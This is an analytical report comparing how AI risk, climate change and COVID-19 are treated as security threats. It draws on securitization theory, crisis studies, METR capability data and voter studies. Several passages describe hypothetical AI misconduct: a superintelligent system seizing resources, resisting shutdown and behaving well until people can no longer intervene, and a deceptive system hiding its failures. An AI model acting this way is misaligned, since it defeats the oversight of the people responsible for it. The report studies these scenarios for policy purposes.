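# AI Risk as a Security Threat, Compared with Climate Change and Pandemics

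## What it means to treat a danger as a security threat

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures beyond ordinary politics. The term comes from international relations, where scholars have applied it to migration, religion, the environment, disease and, more recently, AI risk. AI risk is the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) causes catastrophic harm through accident, through misuse or because people lose control of it. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) found that in the United States, some government agencies wrote about AI in terms of adversaries and national defence, while many scientific bodies wrote about a danger to humanity as a whole.

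It is hard to predict whether calling a danger a security threat will move governments to act. Politicians have described climate change this way for decades, but governments have taken few emergency measures against it. In response to COVID-19, governments confined people to their homes within weeks, and most of those powers had lapsed a few years later. The response to AI risk could plausibly follow either course or neither.

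### The Copenhagen School model

The theory dates from the last years of the Cold War, when security scholars were arguing over whether their field should stick to armies and wars or also cover poverty, migration and pollution. Ole Wæver, then at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, thought both sides had skipped the question of what makes something a security problem. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), he argued that something becomes a security problem when elites declare it to be one. He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had studied utterances that perform an act, such as making a promise or a bet. On this view, an official who calls a development a security problem is claiming a special right to use whatever means will block it, rather than reporting a fact about it.

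Wæver developed the idea into a full theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the founding text of the Copenhagen School. In the model, as Baele and Thomson describe it in their textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, a securitizing actor tells an audience that a threat endangers the survival of a referent object, the thing in need of protection, and calls for extraordinary measures. The actor may be a political leader, a ministry or a pressure group, and the claim is called a securitizing move. Audiences sometimes reject the move, and securitization happens only if they accept it.

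In an invented example, an island republic gets all its internet traffic through one undersea cable, which has broken twice in a year. The defence minister (the actor) tells parliament (the audience) that foreign trawlers are cutting the cable (the threat) and that the republic (the referent object) could not survive a third break. The minister says the navy must have the power to board any nearby vessel without a warrant (the extraordinary measure), and parliament grants it that night.

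Undersea landslides, rather than trawlers, may have cut the cable in the story. Securitization describes how people treat a danger. It isn't evidence that the danger is real or that emergency treatment is wise. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that a successful securitization of AI would show only that somebody had made a persuasive case for the threat. A danger can also be real even if no audience is ever persuaded of it.

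The minister's success depends on more than words. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde allowed for "facilitating conditions", such as the speaker's standing and the setting of the speech, but later writers thought they had neglected the audience. In *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) point out that there is often more than one audience. Mark Salter, for instance, distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations of what makes a claim convincing. Balzacq and his colleagues say the audience to look for is the "enabling" one, which can empower the actor. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to win over British public opinion for the invasion of Iraq, but he won the vote in Parliament, which was enough.

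### The dispute over success

Scholars disagree about when a securitization has succeeded, so a case like climate change can count as a success by one test but not by another.

Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, traces part of the trouble to the 1998 book. In one passage, the book defines securitization as having three components, which are an existential threat, emergency action, and the breaking of rules in a way that affects relations with others. A page earlier, it says that nobody has to adopt an emergency measure, as long as the argument about survival resonates enough to make one legitimate. A few pages later, it says that the audience decides whether securitization succeeds. On Floyd's reading, which seems the most charitable one available, an issue counts as securitized once the audience accepts the threat, and the securitization succeeds once extraordinary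 measures follow.

In the island republic, a case can meet one of these tests and fail another. Suppose parliament applauds the minister but adjourns without voting. The audience has accepted the threat, but no emergency measure exists. Or suppose the minister asks parliament for nothing and orders the coastguard, under existing law, to patrol the cable at night. The threat has changed behaviour, but nobody has broken or rewritten a rule.

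Those who require emergency measures have a decent reason. Wæver has asked how an analyst would recognise security in a new form without some such marker. But liberal democracies often meet threats with ordinary legislation, or with laws they pass for the occasion. Floyd therefore counts a measure as exceptional if it needs a new law or new emergency powers, or if the state uses its existing security apparatus on a problem it has not handled before. Salter requires public debate, audience acceptance and new executive powers. Floyd objects that a government might have wanted the new powers regardless of the threat.

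Acceptance by the audience has the opposite weakness of being hard to observe. Thierry Balzacq and colleagues call the original criteria vague and warn that without better ones researchers will struggle to show that one explanation is better than another. Balzacq's own definition still requires the actor to persuade an audience, but the "customised policy" they are asked to support against the threat need not be exceptional. He also saw officials build up a shared sense of threat without speeches or dramatic declarations, through routine exchanges of information in the European Union's security databases.

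Floyd drops the audience from the test. She holds that securitization succeeds when an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, the actor or someone under the actor's instructions then changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by pointing to that threat. The night patrols pass this test, but so does a selfish securitization in which the minister wants a bigger budget and leaves the cable unprotected. Oddly, if the minister warns the trawlers off and they leave, the securitization has "failed" because nobody has to act, even though the danger is gone.

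Floyd's test comes closest to what officials do, but it covers almost any policy that a minister defends by naming a threat. She accepts this because she thinks practitioners know better than scholars what counts as security. But she went back to a narrower definition of securitization when she wrote about its ethics. Her *Symposium introduction* to a debate on just securitization ties the term to exceptional measures, because they raise the most pressing moral question.

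None of these tests measures whether anyone became safer, which is the most important question when comparing AI with climate change and pandemics. The following sections therefore use three terms of their own, which the scholars above might not accept. A securitizing move *succeeds* when protective measures follow it, whether or not they are extraordinary. It *fades* when attention or measures lapse while the danger remains. It *misfires* when measures follow but miss the danger or make it worse. If trawlers are damaging a cable, guarding it is a success, and letting the power to board boats expire while the trawlers are still there is a fade. If landslides are causing the damage, boarding boats is a misfire, however many the navy boards.

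One episode can pass through more than one of these outcomes. Saying that a danger remains, or that a measure missed it, requires a judgment about the danger itself, which the Copenhagen School deliberately avoided making. The evidence for that judgment has to come from outside the theory. Epidemiology and climate science supply much of the evidence for pandemics and climate change. The evidence on AI is more contested, so any verdict of fade or misfire will be too.

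### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

A government can take a danger seriously without declaring an emergency. Some scholars had argued that risk was the new security, a way of making exceptional measures permanent and extending them to hypothetical dangers. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), Corry replied that they were conflating two different things. Someone who securitizes a danger points to a direct cause of harm, usually an outsider no one can control, and calls for defence against it. To "riskify" a danger is to focus on the conditions that make harm possible and call for lasting changes that make whatever is being protected less vulnerable and improve people's capacity to govern it. Riskification needs no enemy and has no expected end date.

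Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare both with ordinary politics, using a scheme they adapt from Mark Rhinard and colleagues. The table follows their scheme and adds the cable.

| | Threat-based securitization | Riskification | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people say | Something will directly harm the referent object, and its survival is at stake | Conditions exist that could lead to harm | The problem is one that government can measure and adjust |
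| What they demand | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goods |
| What this permits | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs and compromise |
| The cable | The navy boards trawlers without a warrant | The law requires a second cable and a repair ship on permanent standby | Parliament weighs a second cable against a new hospital |

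They applied the scheme to twenty-five American texts on AI, from government, technical organisations, CNN and the *New York Times*, and found all three. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mostly riskification, with "risk" (about 42%) and "regulation" (about 20%) as the dominant codes. Other government texts named adversaries and pressed for urgent action. A 2024 State Department statement did neither and read as ordinary politics. An agency's choice of language seemed to depend on its mandate and its place in government. The sample is small, though, and counting terms measures how agencies talk, which may differ considerably from what they later do.

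Unlike Corry, Franziskus von Lucke, Zehra Wellmann and Thomas Diez, writing on climate change, treat the risk logic as a second kind of securitization. They combine the two kinds with three possible referent objects (a territory, the individual, the planet) to get six ways of talking about climate security. An earlier paper from the same project, *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change* (2013), suggests why they asked whether people could talk about climate security differently. Linking climate to security may help justify larger military budgets while leaving the causes of warming unaddressed.

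This report keeps riskification separate from securitization, as Corry does. Floyd objects that the analyst is deciding who is "doing" security and who is "doing" risk without asking the officials concerned how they see their own work. Her complaint is fair as far as labels go, but a power to board ships and a duty to maintain a second cable are different laws that last for different lengths of time, whatever officials call them. A comparison of what lasts has to distinguish them.

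### Humanity as referent object, and the way back to politics

In 1995 Wæver insisted that the concept of security refers to the state, and he thought "international security" had no tradition of its own. In 2009 he and Buzan set out the concept of macrosecuritization, or securitization on a global scale, where one overarching threat organises many smaller securitizations. In the case of AI, the referent object (what is to be protected) is humanity, whereas in national securitization it is the state, and the threat is usually a rival.

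The two can coexist, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think they conflict over AI. Governments have reason to restrain the technology together if it endangers everyone, but each has reason to hurry if the danger is that a rival gets ahead. The audience for macrosecuritization is also hard to identify, since humanity has no parliament. Balzacq and colleagues report that Buzan and Wæver themselves reached this conclusion. National governments, or the members of the United Nations Security Council, are probably the nearest thing to an enabling audience.

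Desecuritization is the return of an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary politics. Wæver had in mind the Cold War, when the regimes of Eastern Europe treated almost any contact with the West as a threat to their survival, which gave them a pretext for repression. West German leaders, including Willy Brandt, aimed for what Wæver called "less security, more politics". They reasoned that making those regimes feel safer would remove the pretext.

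The Copenhagen scholars generally prefer to return issues to ordinary politics, because emergency treatment narrows debate and strengthens whoever already holds power. Stefan Elbe's work on HIV/AIDS, which Baele and Thomson summarise, finds both benefits and risks in calling the disease a security threat. Doing so could raise awareness and release money, but it could also push the response towards armies and intelligence services with the power to override patients' civil liberties. Floyd defends securitization more strongly. In *When is securitization morally required* she argues that it becomes obligatory once ordinary, less harmful measures have demonstrably failed, and that it is permissible sooner if it has the best chance of working.

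Desecuritization and fading can look alike because the emergency ends in both. If the island republic lays a second cable and lets the boarding power expire, that is desecuritization, because the issue has returned to ordinary politics with the danger much reduced. If the power expires and nothing replaces it, the move has faded.

### Climate change and COVID-19

Securitization scholars keep returning to climate change partly because it fits their theory so badly. Wæver doubted from the start that the environment belonged in the theory, because security had developed as a contest of wills in which one state tries to impose itself on another, and environmental damage is mostly unintentional. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde added that most environmental threats seemed too distant for emergency action, so attempts to securitize them mainly ended in ordinary politics. They also noted the paradox that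 protecting civilization from such threats would require reforming much of it. Oels (2012) found no evidence of extraordinary measures or undemocratic procedures in climate policy, which by Copenhagen criteria meant that securitization had failed. Maria Julia Trombetta, however, reads appeals to environmental security as attempts to give the issue priority and to shift security practice towards prevention. On that reading, the absence of emergency powers is weak evidence that securitization failed.

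Baele and Thomson, by contrast, see COVID-19 as "a textbook case". In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron declared France "at war", Boris Johnson announced "extreme measures", and Donald Trump invoked Pearl Harbor. Every part of the model was clearly present, with leaders as the actors, their citizens as the audience, and curfews and lockdowns as the extraordinary measures. On 2 April Trump placed the production of medical supplies under federal coordination. Sweden was an exception, using softer language about individual responsibility.

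Wæver raised the lack of an intentional enemy as a difficulty for environmental security, but this can't be the whole reason climate change produced so few emergency measures, because the virus had no intentions either and prompted more. Baele and Thomson discuss the two cases separately, but comparing them suggests five features that might explain the difference and could also be used to compare AI risk with both: the time horizon of the danger, the visibility of its harm, the occurrence of triggering events (sudden, widely noticed events that make a danger politically urgent), how easily people can attribute the threat to particular actors, and the role of experts.

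## Slow and sudden dangers, and how far ahead politics must look

A common explanation for the different treatment of climate change and COVID-19 is that climate change is slow and the virus was fast. This explains a lot, but "slow" can mean that harm builds up gradually, that the worst of it lies far ahead, or that there is still plenty of time to act. A danger can be slow in one sense and fast in another, as AI risk may well be.

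### Creeping and acute dangers

Each of these meanings corresponds to a quantity. The speed of onset is how quickly harm that few people notice grows to overwhelm the usual ways of coping. The distance of the worst harm is the time until the damage peaks. The time left for prevention is how long a government can wait before starting work and still finish soon enough to matter.

A creeping danger builds gradually, with no agreed point at which it becomes a crisis, while an acute danger does harm fast enough to force decisions within days or weeks. Both terms describe only how a danger sets in, so a creeping danger may still leave very little time to prevent it.

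Suppose engineers in the island republic find that its undersea cable is corroding and will fail in about ten years. Ordering and laying a new one takes three years, so parliament can safely wait seven years before ordering it. If the engineers had found the corrosion with only two years to go, it would already be too late to replace the cable before it failed, even though the internet would still be working perfectly. Any lag between cause and harm further shortens the time available to act. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the last chance to avoid a given amount of warming comes well before the warming does.

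The standard account of slow dangers, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020), starts from an older grid that sorts crises by how fast they begin and how fast they end. A "fast-burning" crisis begins and ends quickly, while a "creeping" one begins and ends slowly. The paper then defines a creeping crisis as a threat to shared values or life-sustaining systems that evolves over time and space, shows early signs in smaller events, gets varying amounts of attention, and meets only a partial response from the authorities.

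Half of that definition is about attention, so it is useful for describing neglect but less useful for predicting it. If a weak response is part of what makes a crisis creeping, then creeping crises get weak responses by definition. A definition based only on slow onset leaves open whether such crises get weak responses. Boin and colleagues do offer two reasons to expect neglect that don't depend on the wording. Treating a symptom can make attention drop while the cause continues, and a society may recognise a danger but decide to live with it because too many people depend on whatever produces it.

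### Hard cases

HIV is a slow pandemic. Without treatment, an infected person typically stays well for around ten years, so the virus had spread widely before doctors described the first cases of AIDS in 1981. American politicians avoided the subject for years. According to Boin and colleagues, the Reagan administration began to treat AIDS as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. The UN Security Council did not pass a resolution on HIV until 2000. HIV's slow onset makes it similar to climate change in this respect. When people say that AI risk might unfold like a pandemic, they are thinking of a fast respiratory one.

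Boin and colleagues, writing in the first months of COVID-19, called it a creeping crisis, even though it looks like the obvious example of an acute danger. The virus appeared in China in December 2019, and the rest of the world paid little attention. After the first deaths on the American west coast, the mayor of New York was still telling people to keep going to restaurants. The response that Baele and Thomson call a "textbook case" of securitization began only in March 2020.

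COVID-19 seemed slow at first only because people could not see it spreading. An epidemic can grow at the same rate in its quiet early weeks as in its worst ones. If infections double every three days, 100 become 800 in nine days, which nobody will notice in a city of millions. Official counts also lag, because people fall ill some days after they catch the virus and test results take longer still. If the count runs nine days behind, the true epidemic is eight times as large as the official figure.

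Climate change develops slowly, but some of its harm is sudden. The heatwave of summer 2003 killed tens of thousands of Europeans, many of them within a couple of weeks in August. A city can respond to a heatwave within days by opening cool rooms and checking on elderly people who live alone, but dealing with the decades of emissions that make such heat more likely takes far longer. Forest fires are also acute episodes of this creeping danger. Boin and colleagues describe such events as "small bangs" from one central problem.

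A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change keeps itself going. As an ice sheet melts, for instance, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. The world could cross that threshold in an unremarkable year, centuries before most of the flooding. The chance to prevent the flooding would then end abruptly, even though the harm would be slow and distant.

### AI risk covers both kinds

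People who warn about AI have very different events in mind. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how the worst of these could happen. The *decisive* hypothesis is that a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) abruptly causes extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it collapses after an event it would previously have survived.

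The decisive hypothesis is the familiar scenario in which people suddenly lose control of an AI system. Its best-known illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. A highly intelligent system may not have a sensible goal, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and when no one can switch the system off. So the system acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more, and at some point people can no longer intervene. In many versions, it behaves well until then because people would correct it if it openly disobeyed.

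Critics reply that this story requires a large jump in capability or a coordinated betrayal by many systems. If capability rises in small steps, developers should see smaller failures first and learn from them. Kasirzadeh adds that the paperclip story leaves out most of the institutions a real system would have to deal with. People who take the story seriously answer that a deceptive system would hide its failures, and that AI that speeds up AI research could make many small steps happen quickly. The second answer depends on the pace of progress, which is discussed below.

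Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices are easy to hijack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people believe nothing their governments tell them, and regional conflicts grow into wars. None of the earlier harms would have been fatal alone, just as a single tonne of carbon dioxide has little effect on the climate.

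One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a shock spreads, but the claim was that the world could not recover, and economies did recover from COVID-19. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She agrees that the complexity is real and calls for better monitoring of critical thresholds. That seems right, but nobody yet knows where those thresholds are, so a government could not tell how much time it had left.

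In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence to AI step by step, without a single decisive event or an AI system that seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because those systems need human work. For over a century, about 60% of national income in the United States has gone to labour. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge lose out to firms that don't. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can then use their wealth to shape law and public opinion, which brings them more wealth. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence decisions, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

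This process is the clearest example of a slow danger among those compared here. Economic output could rise throughout, which would make it very hard to recognise the process as a crisis.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in both slow scenarios feedback only makes matters worse and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies that threatened them, and others have organised to defend those technologies. Jedlička expects such conflicts over AI to redirect or even reverse the trend, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened.

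This is a good objection, but it is less damaging to Kulveit and colleagues' argument than it first appears. They do consider resistance, and argue that it weakens as people lose the economic leverage that makes strikes and boycotts effective. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will resist while resistance still works.

The remaining picture is catastrophic misuse, in which the AI system does what its user wants, and the user wants to release a pathogen or shut down a power grid. Kasirzadeh cites research by the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals on whether machine learning could help to design poisons similar to the nerve agent VX. The usual objection is that a design is a long way from a weapon. An attacker also needs materials, laboratory skill and a means of delivery, and AI removes only some of these obstacles. But misuse of this kind comes closest to the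 pandemic comparison, because it could start a pandemic. If someone did release an engineered virus, it would spread at an epidemic's speed, regardless of how long the AI behind it took to develop.

Decisive and accumulative risks call for different policies, so declaring AI an emergency does not make clear which kind of risk the measures are meant to address. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and emergency plans. For accumulative risks, she recommends that many separate bodies watch their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. In the terms of the previous section, sudden loss of control lends itself to securitization and slow erosion to riskification.

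### What a delay costs

Whether a danger counts as fast, for political purposes, depends on how quickly anyone can respond to it. If a problem doubles in every period of time *T* and the response takes time *D* to arrive, the problem doubles *D*/*T* times before the response arrives, growing by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*).

For AI, the most widely used doubling time comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% probability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. A two-year delay is fairly optimistic for legislation, since the European Union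 needed more than three years to take its AI Act from proposal to law.

| What grows | Doubling time | Delay | Doublings | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections in a fast epidemic | 3 days | 30 days | 10 | about 1,000-fold |
| Length of task that AI completes | 4 months | 24 months | 6 | 64-fold |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | None: rises by about 2.5 parts per million a year | 24 months | None | about 1% |

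AI capability doubles far more slowly than a virus spreads, but parliaments also act far more slowly than health ministries. Measured by how many doublings occur before the government responds, AI is much closer to an epidemic than to climate change. A health ministry that acts six days sooner faces a quarter as many infections, and a parliament that takes one year instead of two faces 8-fold growth in AI capability instead of 64-fold. Carbon dioxide concentration rises almost linearly, so each year of delay adds roughly the same modest amount. A delay of a few months therefore matters much less, although the damage from warming may rise faster than the concentration does.

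However, the calculation shows how fast AI capability grows, and harm may not grow in proportion. Each new infection carries some chance of illness and death, so a thousand times the infections means roughly a thousand times the suffering. A model that completes tasks 64 times as long might do no damage, or it might do none until it could carry out a whole cyberattack without help, and then do a great deal. Growth can also stop, since epidemics run out of people to infect and AI developers could run short of chips, electricity or ideas.

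The measure has weaknesses. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from three-minute tasks to half-hour tasks is much easier for AI than going from half an hour to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 64-fold increase therefore does not represent a fixed amount of progress. The doubling time is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of 10% in a four-month doubling time would put two-year growth between about 44-fold and 100-fold.

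### How fast AI is moving

The doubling time might also be getting shorter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a leading AI company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

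The uncertainty is wide. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and a comparison that includes other developers' models gives only 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. However, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Halving the four-month doubling time in the calculation above to account for the speed-up would be wrong, since that figure may already include some of the acceleration.

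Faster progress did not mean immediate danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has a further threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires roughly a doubling of pace plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, read the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) as showing that Anthropic had crossed this further threshold. Days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but based this on its expectations for future models.

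The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier within a week of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even the most bullish of the forecasters gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. They also now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

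They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) gives the middle or second half of 2027. Extending staff estimates of how much AI boosts their work gives mid-2028. Their own more elaborate model, limited to runs that matched METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Much of the analysis relies on one partly redacted report about one company, which makes the agreement between these dates less impressive. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's figures imply, and they have not settled on why it was wrong.

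Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecasting record also suggests some caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. That is a respectable result for such specific predictions, but they expected faster progress than occurred.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) thinks they are making the same mistake again. He compared benchmark projections with data that OpenAI and Google had published on AI's work inside the companies. The projection for 1 September was that the best models would complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about twelve minutes. He also finds that the gap is growing. He discusses the possible replies that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that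 some of the recorded tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

METR's later work partly supports him. Its November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the rest of the title describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update found continued exponential gains on some capabilities but much weaker results on tasks that need judgement, Newsroom America reports. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more open-ended tests, was not surprised.

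METR's assessment and Naam's data can both be right. Developers can train a model intensively on problems with checkable answers, and it may improve very fast on those while remaining unreliable in ordinary messy work. The main question is whether this progress carries over to judgement, because the forecast for 2027 depends heavily on research taste continuing to improve. METR's failed test designs are a reason to doubt that it will, though hardly a decisive one given how quickly other weaknesses have disappeared. If the AI Futures Project is right, a law that takes two years to write will come after the event it was meant to prepare for. Governments have more time if Naam is right, but he has not shown how much.

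### Why governments wait

Governments often postpone action even when they accept that a danger is real. One reason is discounting, which means giving a loss less weight the later it falls. At a yearly discount rate *r*, a loss of *L* in *t* years counts today as *L*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. A loss of €100 billion in a century counts as about €5 billion at 3% and €37 billion at 1%, which is why economists argue fiercely about the rate to use for climate change. People discount partly because they expect later generations to be richer and partly out of impatience, which many philosophers think is indefensible when the losses fall on other people.

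At a 3% discount rate, the same loss in three years' time still counts as more than €91 billion. Discounting can therefore help explain the neglect of climate change, and perhaps of gradual disempowerment, but not of a catastrophe that might happen before the next election.

A better explanation for that case is the "tragedy of the uncommons", in which people give too little attention to rare but enormous disasters. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) applies the idea to nuclear weapons. Deterrence may make major wars less frequent but lead to a far worse war when it eventually fails. If the chance of failure is 1% a year, a leader with a four-year term faces a risk of about 4% and may find that acceptable, but over a century the risk is 63%. Each generation benefits from deterrence and leaves most of the expected harm to its successors, who then face the same choice.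 Surveys suggest that few people reason so cynically. Many Americans and Russians have thought that a nuclear war could well kill them but did not list it among their country's main problems, apparently because it seemed distant and they could do nothing about it.

AI fits this pattern if its risk is spread over many years or many models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays more than the last, but reaching the top one kills everybody, and nobody knows where the top is, so climbing one more rung always looks like a reasonable bet. AI fits less well if humanity has to get through the danger only once, by building advanced systems that reliably do what people intend. But that work may never be finished, in which case the yearly risk would persist, much as the nuclear risk does.

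The Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, is that people can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy and the state have grown around it and change has become expensive. Scholars still use the idea widely, and Genus and Stirling review his work for lessons on responsible innovation in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

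The atomic bomb is a grim example of a danger that became obvious only after it had become hard to act on. When the bomb was new, leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* recounts that Harry Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. People disagreed about whether the bomb really threatened humanity's survival. By the time most of them accepted that it did, the great powers had built their security on it. In the terms used here, the macrosecuritizing move failed when it would have been easier to act on.

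The dilemma separates AI from epidemics more sharply than any growth rate does. Waiting made the coronavirus outbreak larger, but no one's livelihood came to depend on the virus, and no government wanted to keep it. Fossil fuels already had an industry to defend them, and powered most of the world's transport and heating, long before governments began to worry about the climate. With AI, delay appears both to increase the danger, as in an epidemic, and to let the technology become entrenched, as fossil fuels did. Kulveit and colleagues point out that entrenchment can even begin before the technology arrives. If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop training for it, and after some years there may be few left who could do the work without AI.

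## How visible the harm is

Slow dangers also tend to be hard to see, and people may neglect them more for that reason than because they are slow. Harm is visible here if lay people can perceive it and connect it to its cause without instruments or experts. The island republic's broken cable meets only the first part of this definition. Everyone notices within seconds that the internet has stopped, but nobody on shore can tell whether a trawler or a landslide cut the cable.

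The visibility hypothesis is that audiences are more likely to accept a claim of threat when they can see the harm. They sometimes accept such claims without seeing it. In 2003 the British Parliament voted for war in Iraq largely because of weapons that its members had never seen and that turned out not to exist. The hypothesis allows for such exceptions, and it seems to fit the contrast between climate change and COVID-19.

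### Weather and opinion

Much of the harm from climate change appears only in statistics. Heat often kills by overloading a weak heart, and the death certificate may list only the heart condition. Researchers therefore estimated the toll of the 2003 heatwave by counting all deaths in those weeks and subtracting the number expected in the same weeks of a normal summer.

The rest of the harm comes through the weather, and a hot week feels the same whatever caused it. People again need experts, this time to estimate how much emissions contributed to a particular heatwave. People also get used to the change. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used more than two billion Twitter posts to study which temperatures Americans find worth mentioning. People seemed to judge what is normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier,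 so a run of hot summers soon stops seeming unusual.

In *Recent improvement and projected worsening of weather in the United States* (2016), Egan and Mullin found that 80% of Americans lived in counties where the weather had become more pleasant over four decades, mainly because winters were milder.

The same two researchers had earlier tested whether local weather changes what people believe about global warming. *Turning Personal Experience into Political Attitudes* (2012) matched people's answers in national surveys with the temperature where they lived in the preceding days. Because nobody chooses the week's weather, this comes close to a random experiment. For every 3°F (1.7°C) above normal, people were about one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming. A week that was 9°F above normal would thus persuade about three people in a hundred, and the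 effect soon wore off.

People notice a wildfire more readily than a warm week. *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Hazlett and Mildenberger, 2020) compared Californian neighbourhoods that had burned at different times. It used votes on ballot measures that would cost residents money, a tougher test of support than a survey answer. Support for climate-related measures rose by 5 to 6 percentage points within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire, but the effect was close to zero beyond 15 kilometres.

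The rise came almost entirely from Democratic areas. Republicans could see the flames just as well, but presumably fewer connected the fires to climate change. So seeing the harm changed votes mostly among people who already believed in climate change, which is a reason to doubt that worsening weather will settle the argument.

### Case counts and full hospitals

The coronavirus was also hard to see at first. Many infected people felt nothing, and the others had a cough and a fever that could have been flu. Only a laboratory test could identify the virus, and in February 2020 most countries had too few tests.

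By the middle of March 2020, the harm from Covid-19 was on television every evening. Army lorries carried coffins out of Bergamo, in northern Italy, because the local crematorium could not keep up. Health ministries published new cases and deaths each day, and hospitals filled up in cities where people had relatives.

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) used mobile-phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million businesses to measure how Americans responded to COVID-19. Visits fell by 60 percentage points. By comparing places in the same commuting zone that had different rules, they found that legal orders accounted for only 7 of those points. People began staying away before the orders took effect, and the number of deaths reported in their county strongly influenced how much they stayed away. This suggests that much of the public had accepted the threat before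 anyone compelled them to act on it, although avoiding businesses isn't the same as supporting a lockdown.

The pandemic death count is also a statistic, so under a strict reading of the definition it shouldn't count as visible harm. Yet it moved people, while the toll of a heatwave mostly doesn't. One likely reason is that each death in the daily figures was a particular person with a diagnosis, and readers might know the family. An estimate of excess deaths from a heatwave doesn't identify who died, and it usually appears after the weather has cooled.

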